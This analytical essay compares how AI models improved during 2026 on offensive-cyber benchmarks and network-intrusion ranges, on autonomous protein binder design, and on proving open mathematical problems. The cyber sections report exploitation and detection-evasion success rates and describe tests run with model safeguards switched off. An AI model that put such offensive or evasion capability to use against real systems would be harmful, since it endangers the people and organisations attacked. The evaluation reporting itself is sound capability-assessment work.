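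*ExploitGym* (2026) is a larger benchmark, with 898 known flaws in common programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. By default, the testers switch off the standard defences and give each model two hours per flaw. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 flaws and Mythos Preview on 157. Including successes that used a flaw other than the intended one raises the totals to 36 and 226. Some of the flaws probably can't lead to a full exploit. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% can, so Mythos Preview's 157 successes cover roughly a quarter of the exploitable flaws.

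GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 flaws in ExploitGym, about three quarters of Mythos Preview's total, but on at most one in Lee and Brumley's tests on ExploitBench. The most likely reason is that ExploitBench leaves V8's defences on. When the testers turned on the standard defences in ExploitGym, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero. So the same two models can look fairly close or very far apart depending on how well the target is protected. Defences may not be the whole explanation, because the benchmarks also differ in their flaws and time limits. Lee and Brumley point out that with a two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others, so a model could lose just because it responds slowly.

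Cheng and colleagues also ran SCONE-bench, in which models had to find flaws in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money, and use them to steal the funds in a simulation. Each model got eight tries at each of 12 contracts whose real-world exploits came to light after January 1, 2026, too late for any model to have learned about them in training. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next-best Anthropic model.

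Most of that gap came from contracts that the other models failed to exploit, including one that only Mythos Preview could exploit. When a few contracts hold much of the money, one extra success can add millions of dollars. With only 12 contracts, a different selection might have given a much larger or smaller lead. The 75% lead is still small compared with the differences on the other tests, perhaps because models released shortly before Mythos Preview could already exploit many of the contracts.

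Mythos Preview's results didn't stay unusual for long. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to the security company MindFort, this version of the benchmark had 20 flaws, so the score isn't comparable with the earlier 21 out of 41. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The score on recent flaws may be lower because they are harder, or because GPT-6 Astra saw public discussions of the older ones during training.

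### OpenAI's models on current software

Not every new model is much better than the one before it at finding and exploiting software flaws. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Sol as only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. The older model had also found the most severe flaws that Sol found, and its cost per success was about the same or slightly lower.

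GPT-6 Astra was a much bigger step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with Sol on three sets of tests. FrontierCyber uses current software and devices with no planted flaws and no known way to break in. CyScenarioBench consists of complete multi-stage attacks, and the third set consists of short tasks, each with a single objective.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
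| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| – Easy | 14% | 63% |
| – Medium | 15% | 30% |
| – Hard | 17% | 39% |
| – Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra more than doubled the number of FrontierCyber challenges solved, and it found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. Because a model has to find a flaw before exploiting it, these results don't show which skill improved more.

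Irregular assigns the difficulty levels based on its own predictions. Sol solved slightly more of the Hard challenges than of the Easy ones, so the predictions can't be a very good guide to what is difficult for a model. But neither model seems able to solve the Elite challenges, and Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

On the short tasks, Sol was already close to the maximum in two of the three groups, so Astra had little room to improve. In the third group, avoiding detection, both models succeeded only about half the time. Astra had room to improve there, but its extra capability made almost no difference.

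Small changes in these scores mean little. Sol scored 98%, 91% and 56% on the three groups of short tasks when Irregular first tested it, four to six points higher than in the later comparison. Its average on CyScenarioBench fell from 28% to 27% between the two reports, so Astra's 59% is well outside that variation.

### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit for one program is usually only part of an attack. An intruder may also have to explore the network, steal passwords and move from one machine to another. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own cyber ranges to test whether models can do all this.

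One test, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

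Mythos Preview's six-step lead therefore became a lead of three completed attacks to none. But ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about one time in ten.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial control systems, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network and never reached the industrial systems. A range can't test a model's ability at later steps if the model can't get past an earlier one.

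AISI had built a tougher range by the end of the year. "Zero Energy" simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard security practices and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, contains no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

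| Model | Completed attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which cost about $50.

This is the clearest sign of a threshold effect in the public record, because the success rate rose from zero to 100% between one model and the next. Both Astra models could complete the range, so the measured differences between them were in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60% less. The test can't establish which is more reliable, because a model with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed in all 12 attempts about 7% of the time.

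AISI had expected the range to last much longer. It also reports that the Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses and testing them, which it had not seen any model do on its earlier ranges. The jump therefore probably involved more than making fewer mistakes in a familiar routine. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts.

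AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. It was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons and the systems lacked the latest updates.

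AISI also misconfigured the range. The models had no passwords, but the error let them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, so in effect they started with a foothold inside the network.

All three models had these advantages, so none of them explains why Sol failed where the Astra models succeeded. But they make the range easier than AISI intended. Without the foothold, the Astra models might have succeeded less often or not at all. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the foothold matters.

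### Did the models get better at finding flaws?

The number of newly found flaws rose just as sharply in 2026. Expert Insights' *Claude's Mythos Model Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities after an early version of Mythos Preview examined Firefox, compared with 22 after the work with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI found that reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

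More flaws may be found because the model is better or because the search is bigger. Anthropic had just set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to use it, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added more. Epoch AI therefore could not tell how much of the rise was due to the model and how much to the money. Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer for Firefox, described the advance in terms of cost rather than capability. He said the model could find every type of vulnerability that humans can, but Mozilla did not report any entirely new types.

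The best case for scepticism comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program. It is among the most heavily audited software, and several AI tools had reportedly scanned it before. Mythos Preview found one real vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

That result could mean that Mythos Preview is no better at discovery than the older tools, or that those tools had left so little to find that even a far better model would have found almost nothing. Either way, the older tools must have been good, since a much stronger exploit builder could add only one minor flaw to their findings.

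AISLE, a security start-up, says that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. This suggests that recognising such flaws doesn't take an exceptional model. Finding them in a huge program is harder, though, and a model that can recognise a flaw somebody else has found might still raise hundreds of false alarms if it had to search the whole program.

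IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank analysis, instead puts Mythos Preview's biggest advance in discovery, though it adds that AI had already been improving rapidly there. Much of the disagreement may come from what people mean by discovery. The advance was enormous if discovery means how many flaws defenders found once they had the model, but there is much less evidence if it means how many flaws a model finds for a given budget. Epoch AI noted in June that every benchmark for finding flaws in source code was already saturated or also tested exploitation.

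Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points compared the models on fairly equal terms, since each model got one run at each entry point. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6. This is only a rough measure of discovery, because a crash isn't always a security flaw and one run may have used more computing than another. The result suggests a real improvement, but a far smaller one than the twelvefold difference in the Firefox counts.

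Mythos Preview may also have helped defenders by being right more often. Project Glasswing participants such as the internet company Cloudflare reported few false alarms, as did curl's maintainers, even though they received four. Carlini and colleagues had security contractors check 198 of the model's reports, and the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Epoch AI attributes the low number of false alarms partly to the model's skill at exploitation, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Better exploitation can therefore make a model's reports more useful even if it finds no more flaws than before.

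### Why exploitation improved more than discovery

An exploit is a chain of steps, and each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose that exploiting a flaw in ExploitGym takes 50 steps, that any error makes the attempt fail, and that all the flaws are equally hard. A model would need to get each step right 92.1% of the time to exploit 15 of the 898 flaws, and 96.6% of the time to exploit 157. A model can therefore get ten times as many successes by cutting its error rate by a little more than half.

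The same calculation applies to the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests. Raising the success rate from 27% to 59% requires about 60% fewer fatal errors, whatever the number of steps. Real flaws vary in difficulty, and models can often correct their mistakes, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

Finding flaws usually resembles running many separate searches. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A model half as likely to succeed in each run would need about twice as many runs to do equally well, which would cost roughly $40,000. If a model is ten times less likely to build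 an exploit, the same result costs ten times as much, and a model with no chance of building one will fail on any budget.

Results are easy to check both when finding flaws and when exploiting them, at least for flaws that make a program crash. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. Defenders with a weaker model can therefore keep searching and discard the failures, which helps explain why models were already finding so many flaws before Mythos Preview.

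The gap between two models also depends on the difficulty of the task. By 2026 most strong models could make a program crash, but taking full control of a well-protected program is much harder. The gap should be widest when a task's difficulty falls between the two models' abilities, and the results mostly follow that pattern. On ExploitBench, all the models could trigger flaws, but only Mythos Preview could regularly get full control. Sol and Astra were close on short network attacks, which both could do, and level on Elite challenges, which neither could do. They were far apart on whole attacks and on "Zero Energy".

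A high fixed bar explains only part of Mythos Preview's lead in exploitation, because the model had probably also improved more at exploitation than at causing crashes. If the quality of a model's attempts follows a bell curve, the increase in minor crashes from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview corresponds to an improvement of about 0.4 standard deviations. With that margin, Opus 4.6 would be expected to achieve complete control in two or three cases, compared with Mythos Preview's ten. It achieved none, which could be bad luck. But on ExploitGym, the rise from 15 successes to 157 corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations.

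Carlini and colleagues say that these abilities came from general improvements in Mythos Preview's coding, reasoning and capacity to work independently, and that Anthropic did not deliberately train the model for them. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published the model's training data. But the claim is plausible, since building an exploit requires all three skills at once.

An active defender would add another way for each step to fail. If a security team had a 5% chance of catching an intruder at every step of a 32-step attack, a model that never made a mistake would finish only 19% of the time. A model that was better at avoiding detection would have a large advantage, but avoiding detection is the one skill in Irregular's tests that hardly changed from Sol to Astra, so the difference between those two models could be much smaller on a network that people were watching.

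## What happens when protein design models improve?

A computer can quickly check whether an exploit works, but somebody has to make a newly designed protein and test it in a laboratory, which usually takes weeks. Each attempt takes time and money, so a model that needs fewer attempts should have a large advantage. Specialist models for designing antibodies improved greatly in 2025. General models such as Claude can now operate specialist design models on their own, but Anthropic found only a small difference between a stronger and a weaker version of Claude at this work.

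### Designing a protein that binds

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Many medicines work by binding (attaching tightly) to a protein in the body, called the target, and blocking it, activating it or delivering something to it. Antibodies, which the immune system makes, are the best-known natural binders. Drug companies usually find new antibodies by immunising animals or screening huge collections. To design a binder from scratch, researchers instead start from the target's structure and choose a patch on its surface. A model proposes new proteins that should fit the patch, and a laboratory makes the most promising ones and measures whether they bind.

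The hit rate is the share of tested designs that bind. If every design has the same independent chance, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives these results:

| Hit rate | Chance of at least one hit in 20 designs | Designs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 18% | about 300 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 16% | 97% | 18 |

A small laboratory can test 20 designs one by one, but to test 3,000 it needs equipment for screening large numbers at once, or a partner that has it. If each test cost $100, a 95% chance of at least one hit would cost about $300,000 at a hit rate of 0.1% and about $1,800 at 16%.

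For a laboratory that can afford only 20 tests, a rise in the hit rate from 1% to 5% makes finding at least one hit likely. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is proportionally larger, but the laboratory would still fail about four times out of five. Above 16%, further increases barely help if one hit is enough.

### From 0.1% to 16%

Before 2025, antibody design was usually far below this threshold. According to the Chai Discovery Team's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), hit rates rarely exceeded 0.1%. The team tested 701 antibody designs from its new specialist model, Chai-2, and 109 (about 16%) bound.

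Chai-2 was also better than its predecessor, Chai-1, at predicting how an antibody and its target fit together. It made highly accurate predictions for 34% of pairs, compared with 17% for Chai-1. This doubling in accuracy accompanied a more than hundredfold rise in the hit rate, but the 0.1% baseline comes from other groups' methods, so it doesn't show how many hits Chai-1 would have produced. The team also improved the part of the system that generates designs, so better prediction may explain only some of the gain.

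The improvement behind the jump was probably not small either. The earlier bell-curve calculation puts the rise from 0.1% to 16% at about two standard deviations, compared with 1.2 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym.

Chai-2's proportional gain was smaller on an easier task, designing miniproteins, which are small proteins with simpler shapes than antibodies. Of its 111 miniprotein designs, 75 (68%) bound their targets. Its success rate on each of the five targets was at least three times that of the next-best method. Earlier methods had already found binders for four of the five, so there was much less room for a hundredfold improvement.

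### Hits cluster on easy targets

The Chai team chose 52 targets that had no known antibody in the main public database of protein structures. In a single round, it tested up to 20 designs of each antibody type per target and found at least one binder for 26 targets.

The simple formula predicts hits on far more than the observed 50% of targets. The team tested an average of 13 or 14 designs per target, so a uniform 16% hit rate should have produced at least one hit on about 90% of the targets, or roughly 47 of 52. The formula fails because some targets are much easier than others. If the team had divided its designs evenly between the targets that produced a hit and those that didn't, about 31% of the designs would have bound in the first group and none in the second. For a laboratory interested in one particular target, the 50% success rate across targets is therefore more useful than the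 16% hit rate.

How hard it is to design a binder for a protein often depends on the protein's surface. The Chai team describes the binding site on TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, as very flat and polar, which makes it particularly hard to design for. Chai-2 found miniprotein binders for it, which the team believes no computational method had done before.

After 20 failures, a laboratory can't tell whether the target is impossible or the laboratory was just unlucky. If the true hit rate were 5%, 20 designs would all fail 36% of the time, and another 40 would have an 87% chance of producing at least one hit. If the rate were zero, the laboratory would waste its money on the extra designs.

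*JAM-2: Fully computational design of drug-like antibodies with high success rates* describes another specialist model, from the company Nabla Bio, whose results cluster by target just as clearly. Nabla Bio tested 45 full-length antibody designs for each target, and an average of 18% bound. If the rate were 18% for every target, all 45 designs would fail for only about one target in 7,500. But all 45 failed for four of the nine targets on which Nabla Bio compared its full-length antibodies with Chai-2's designs.

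The company got around this by also trying nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Nanobodies and full-length antibodies each succeeded on every target where the other failed. Trying a different type of binder can therefore help more than testing more designs of the same type.

### Comparing the specialist models

By the end of 2025, several companies had reported antibody hit rates far above 0.1%. The Latent Labs Team's *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports binders for half of its targets, the same share Chai-2 had reached six months earlier. In *Precision at Every Scale* (2025), Cha, Cho and colleagues tested a system called GaluxDesign on eight sites on six target proteins.

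| System | Designs tested | Share that bound | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-2 | up to 20 of each type per target | 16% | 26 of 52 targets |
| JAM-2 | 45 of each type per target | 39% of nanobodies, 18% of full antibodies (averages) | 16 of 16 targets |
| Latent-X2 | 4 to 24 of each type per target | up to 25% in the best experiments | 9 of 18 targets |
| GaluxDesign | 50 per site | 10.5% or 31.5% | 7 or 8 of 8 sites |

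GaluxDesign has two hit rates because Cha and colleagues used two definitions of a hit. Of 400 designs, 126 (31.5%) gave a detectable signal in the laboratory test, but only 42 (10.5%) gave a signal nine times as strong, which indicates much tighter binding. Chai-2's hit rate is 16%, so GaluxDesign looks about twice as good by the looser definition but worse by the stricter one. Cha and colleagues chose the looser definition to match those in other companies' studies, so 31.5% is probably the fairer number to compare with Chai-2's.

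Even with a common definition, the studies are hard to compare because they used different targets, types of antibody and numbers of designs. To reduce these differences, Cha and colleagues ran GaluxDesign on nine targets that Chai-2 and JAM-2 had also attempted. GaluxDesign found binders for eight, JAM-2 for five and Chai-2 for four. But GaluxDesign had 50 designs per target, JAM-2 had 45 and Chai-2 had at most 20. On a target where 2% of designs bind, 20 designs have a 33% chance of including at least one binder, and 50 have a 64% chance. The ranking could therefore partly reflect how many designs each company tested.

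The form of the target protein matters too. All of the Chai-2 nanobodies designed for the target TNFL9 bound to it, while none of JAM-2's did. Nabla Bio, a competitor of Chai, suggests that the Chai team's version of the target may have clumped together, which lets a weak binder attach at several points at once and look stronger than it is. This would be a reason to distrust the Chai-2 result. Latent-X2 also produced binders for TNFL9, with 5 hits among 24 designs, so it is clearly possible to design binders for this target.

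Companies developed and tested all four systems, so each had an interest in a high number and considerable freedom in how to get it. Comparing the models by computer instead would not solve the problem, because a design model's score can depend on which program scores it. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different structure-prediction programs could pick out the binders from a large set of designs with known laboratory results. The programs mostly found different binders, and none was best on every target.

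These problems make it hard to say which specialist model is best, but they can't account for the jump. GaluxDesign's two definitions of a hit differ by a factor of three, and even the stricter one gives a hit rate about a hundred times the earlier 0.1%. The jump also didn't leave one company without competitors.

### Does a stronger general model design better binders?

A specialist model only proposes proteins or predicts their structures. Somebody still has to choose the site on the target, decide which models to use and select the best designs. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an attempt to let Claude do all three, and *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) is the technical report. Claude used only open-source design models, which anyone can download. *Latent-Y* (2026) describes another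 autonomous drug-design agent, built on Latent-X2 and available to selected partners.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview written instructions, a computing budget and 16 targets. The models made every design decision themselves and delivered 30 miniprotein designs per target in each run. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs without knowing which model had produced each one. One target gave unusable measurements, but for the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs bound (27%), and 14 of those targets had at least one binder.

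Both models worked on the same set of targets in a single 48-hour session. Mythos Preview also worked on each target separately for 24 hours. These are the results for the 13 targets that all three sets of runs had in common:

| | Designs that bound | Targets with a binder |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets at once | 88 of 390 (22.6%) | 12 of 13 |
| Mythos Preview, all targets at once | 104 of 390 (26.7%) | 11 of 13 |
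| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 143 of 390 (36.7%) | 11 of 13 |

Under the same conditions, the stronger model's hit rate was 4.1 percentage points higher. If the two models were equally good and the designs were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. On the bell-curve calculation, the gap corresponds to an improvement of only 0.13 standard deviations. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitGym was far larger, but that comparison was with the older Opus 4.6.

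Elicitation mattered more than the choice of model. Having the model work on one target at a time added 39 hits, while switching from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview added 16. The one-target set-up also gave the model 2.8 times as much computing per target, so Shanehsazzadeh can't tell whether the extra attention or the extra computing made the difference.

The weaker model, Opus 4.8, did better on one important target, TNFα. It produced 12 binders from 90 designs, while Mythos Preview produced none from 60. Anthropic doesn't know why. Eight of the 12 binders were variations on a single basic shape, so that one shape accounts for most of the difference. Anthropic ran nearly every combination of model, set-up and target only once, so another attempt might have reversed the result.

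The small gap makes sense if specialist models handle most of the difficult parts of protein design. In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, Wilke (2026) points out that Claude used existing design tools and contributed no new ones. When Claude ranked its designs by how promising they were, it did about as well as the computer score it had largely relied on. Two general models that use the same tools and rely on the same score will probably choose similar designs.

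Anthropic's instructions may also have narrowed the gap. They ran to about 16,000 words, which Wilke compares to a PhD thesis on protein design. In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, Horsman (2026) argues that the real advance is that non-experts can now run a design project by describing it in ordinary language. About two thirds of the instructions cover topics such as pacing the work and checking results, and Anthropic revised those parts until Claude could reliably keep working for 24 to 48 hours. There may be a threshold effect that the comparison can't detect, because both models could finish, while a model that lost its way after a few hours would deliver no designs.

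### How good were Claude's designs?

Anthropic puts the typical hit rate for this kind of project at 10% to 15%. Its own hit rate was higher, but the targets were familiar. Adaptyv, the testing company, says that Anthropic took them from Adaptyv's earlier public competitions, hackathons and standard benchmark. On six targets from those competitions and hackathons, Claude's hit rate was clearly higher than the other entrants' on four and about the same on two. Claude had access to the results for four of the six while it worked, so the comparison was not equal. Shanehsazzadeh did not test human experts with the same tools and budget, and doesn't claim that Claude would beat them.

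Hit rates again varied between targets, from 72 of 90 designs for TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, to 0 of 90 for a bacterial protein called MBP. Designs for the three least successful targets had computer scores only slightly lower than those for some of the successful targets, so Claude couldn't have predicted which targets would fail.

A small laboratory could still have saved a lot of money by testing only the designs Claude ranked highest. Across 41 combinations of target and set-up, testing all 30 designs found a binder in 36 cases, while testing only the top five would have found a binder in 27 cases. The laboratory would have had three quarters of the successes with one sixth of the tests. The top five designs had a hit rate of 44%, so if their results had been independent, they would have included a binder in about 39 cases. The actual number was only 27 because even the top-ranked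 designs tended to succeed or fail together.

Computing was a larger obstacle for most laboratories. In *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Anthropic says it allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target, more than the vast majority of protein designers could spend. Wilke estimates that most leading groups use similar amounts, so computing might not explain Claude's advantage over them. Anthropic has since used Claude to speed up more than 30 specialist models by about four times on average, and is releasing the improved code to everyone. A stronger general model can therefore reduce its owner's advantage by making specialist models cheaper for competitors to run.

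Results on less familiar targets have been more modest. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes a later project on antivenoms, in which an internal research model worked from a prompt and four follow-up messages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) reports that 17 of the 211 designs (8%) bound, covering four of the five toxins. The targets and instructions were different from Mythos Preview's, so the lower hit rate doesn't mean that the model was worse. But hit rates of 27% or 35% may not carry over to a new problem.

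### From a binder to a medicine

A binder can attach to its target without doing anything useful. Neither company measured whether Claude's designs changed what their targets do, and nobody has yet shown that any of the 17 toxin binders can neutralise venom. Researchers also need to check that a binder attaches to the right place on its target and does not attach to other proteins.

A potential drug must then be easy to make, stay stable in storage and not clump together. The Latent Labs team compared its binders with existing antibody drugs on four such properties, and 47% met the standard on all four. Laboratories therefore have a reason to want more than one hit. If each hit had an independent 47% chance of meeting the standard, a laboratory with four hits would have a 92% chance that at least one did. Similar designs may share the same faults, which would lower that chance. Chai-2 produced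 about four hits for each target on which it succeeded. A higher hit rate can therefore still be useful after the first hit is almost certain.

The immune system may also attack a new protein. The Latent Labs team exposed blood cells from ten healthy people to four of its designs and saw no immune reaction. That is encouraging, but if one patient in 20 reacted badly, a group of ten would include none of them 60% of the time. The designs still had to go through animal studies and clinical trials, and the team notes that most drug candidates fail in trials. Miniproteins are also at a disadvantage because they are not yet a standard type of drug. Anthropic calls a tight binder "just the first step" towards a drug.

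These later stages limit how much time better design can save. Chai-2's process takes about a day of computing and two weeks of laboratory work, and a team of four at Nabla Bio covered 16 targets in under four weeks. If developing a drug takes ten years and finding a binder used to take six months of that, cutting that step to one month would shorten the project by only about 4%. Better design could save much more if it also produced candidates that were less likely to fail in trials, but the published results don't yet show whether it does.

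Protein design can also be misused. In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic warned that, without strong safeguards, increasingly autonomous AI could help people carry out dangerous biological research, including developing bioweapons. The company therefore withheld protein design from general access in Claude Fable 5 and planned to offer it to scientists through a trusted-access programme. The specialist models are open-source, so this restricts access to Claude's help but not to the tools themselves. The binder study used medical and standard benchmark targets, so its hit rates don't measure how much a model could help someone cause harm. Developers assess that risk separately, using the capability thresholds in their safety policies.

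## What happens when models do research?

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language far faster than a laboratory can test a protein. A better model should therefore gain an advantage in mathematics much as it does in software exploitation, and in 2026 AI went from solving an occasional open problem to solving hundreds at once. Yet two companies nearly tied on one of the year's biggest breakthroughs. An AI lab that uses its best model to build a better one could plausibly widen its lead with each round, but the public evidence doesn't show any lab pulling away from its closest rival.

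### Hundreds of proofs in one night

In May 2026 OpenAI resolved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggested at the time that such successes might remain rare, but he admitted in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) that this idea had not held up. OpenAI had solved ten more open problems in August, and on September 8 it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow.

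Four weeks later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

The numbers one, ten and 372 don't show how much the models improved, although they look like a threshold effect. OpenAI may have tried far more problems in the autumn or spent far more on each one. The counts of newly found software flaws have the same weakness.

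Fortnow also notes that the AI solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. A success rate that low is workable when the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, because mathematicians don't have to read thousands of failed proofs to find the good ones. OpenAI had translated some of the October results into Lean, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard problems.

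At a success rate of 10%, a small improvement would matter a lot. By the earlier bell-curve calculation, a model that was better by half a standard deviation would solve about 22% of the same problems. If the problems had the same order of difficulty for both models, more than half of those the better model solved would be ones the other couldn't. A laboratory with such a lead could publish many results that its rival couldn't match on the same budget.

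### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis held

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a long list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition.

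With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so 30 switches give about a billion and each further switch doubles the number. Researchers knew cleverer methods than trying every setting, but with all of them, each extra switch still multiplied the worst-case time by some fixed factor. The hypothesis held that no method could avoid this. In symbols, there is some fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least

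$$2^{cn}$$

According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm needs a time of roughly

$$2^{O\left(n \,\log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false. But it shrinks very slowly. If we ignore the unstated constant that the O stands for and use logarithms to base 2, the fraction is about 0.97 for a million switches and 0.84 for a trillion.

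The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the paper's own settings, the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches or conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. Fortnow (2026) predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method in today's 3-SAT software.

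The result matters much more in theory. *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed ETH or a stronger hypothesis. Many of them used that assumption to argue that the best known method for some other problem could hardly be improved. Those arguments have lost their support, though Computational Complexity points out that their conclusions could still be true. The algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT takes far too many switches.

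### What was being first worth?

Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The paper came out within about a day of OpenAI's and describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's model also found its algorithm on October 16.

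If that is right, the world would have learned just as soon that the hypothesis was false even if one of the two companies had never attempted the problem. OpenAI published first, but only by hours, and it spent most of the ten days between discovery and publication making the result readable. Novaknown, citing the journal *Science*, says that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

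OpenAI gained some attention by moving first. It had recruited the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, the hypothesis's originators, to organise a public examination of the proof. Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers. But both companies can fairly say they refuted the hypothesis, and a lead of a few hours doesn't affect a scientific reputation much.

Neither company could keep the ideas to itself after publication. By October 28 two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a simpler proof, and another researcher had used the result to draw a new conclusion about how fast one kind of theoretical computer can imitate another. Anyone could then build on the simplest version, regardless of who had found it.

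A commercially valuable discovery might have gone differently, because a company that finds a better way to train models can keep it secret and use it immediately, without spending ten days on a readable paper. Even then, the company couldn't know whether a rival had made the same discovery that day. Its advantage would last only until someone else made the discovery, and in this case there may have been no lead at all.

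Two discoveries on the same day would be a surprising coincidence, with a chance of about one in 60 if each company had been equally likely to succeed on any day in a two-month period. Perhaps both tried their newest models on the same famous problems after OpenAI's release of October 6. Either way, the tie suggests that both companies' models became capable enough at about the same time. It is weaker evidence of how far behind everyone else was, since nobody outside the two companies had access to their internal models.

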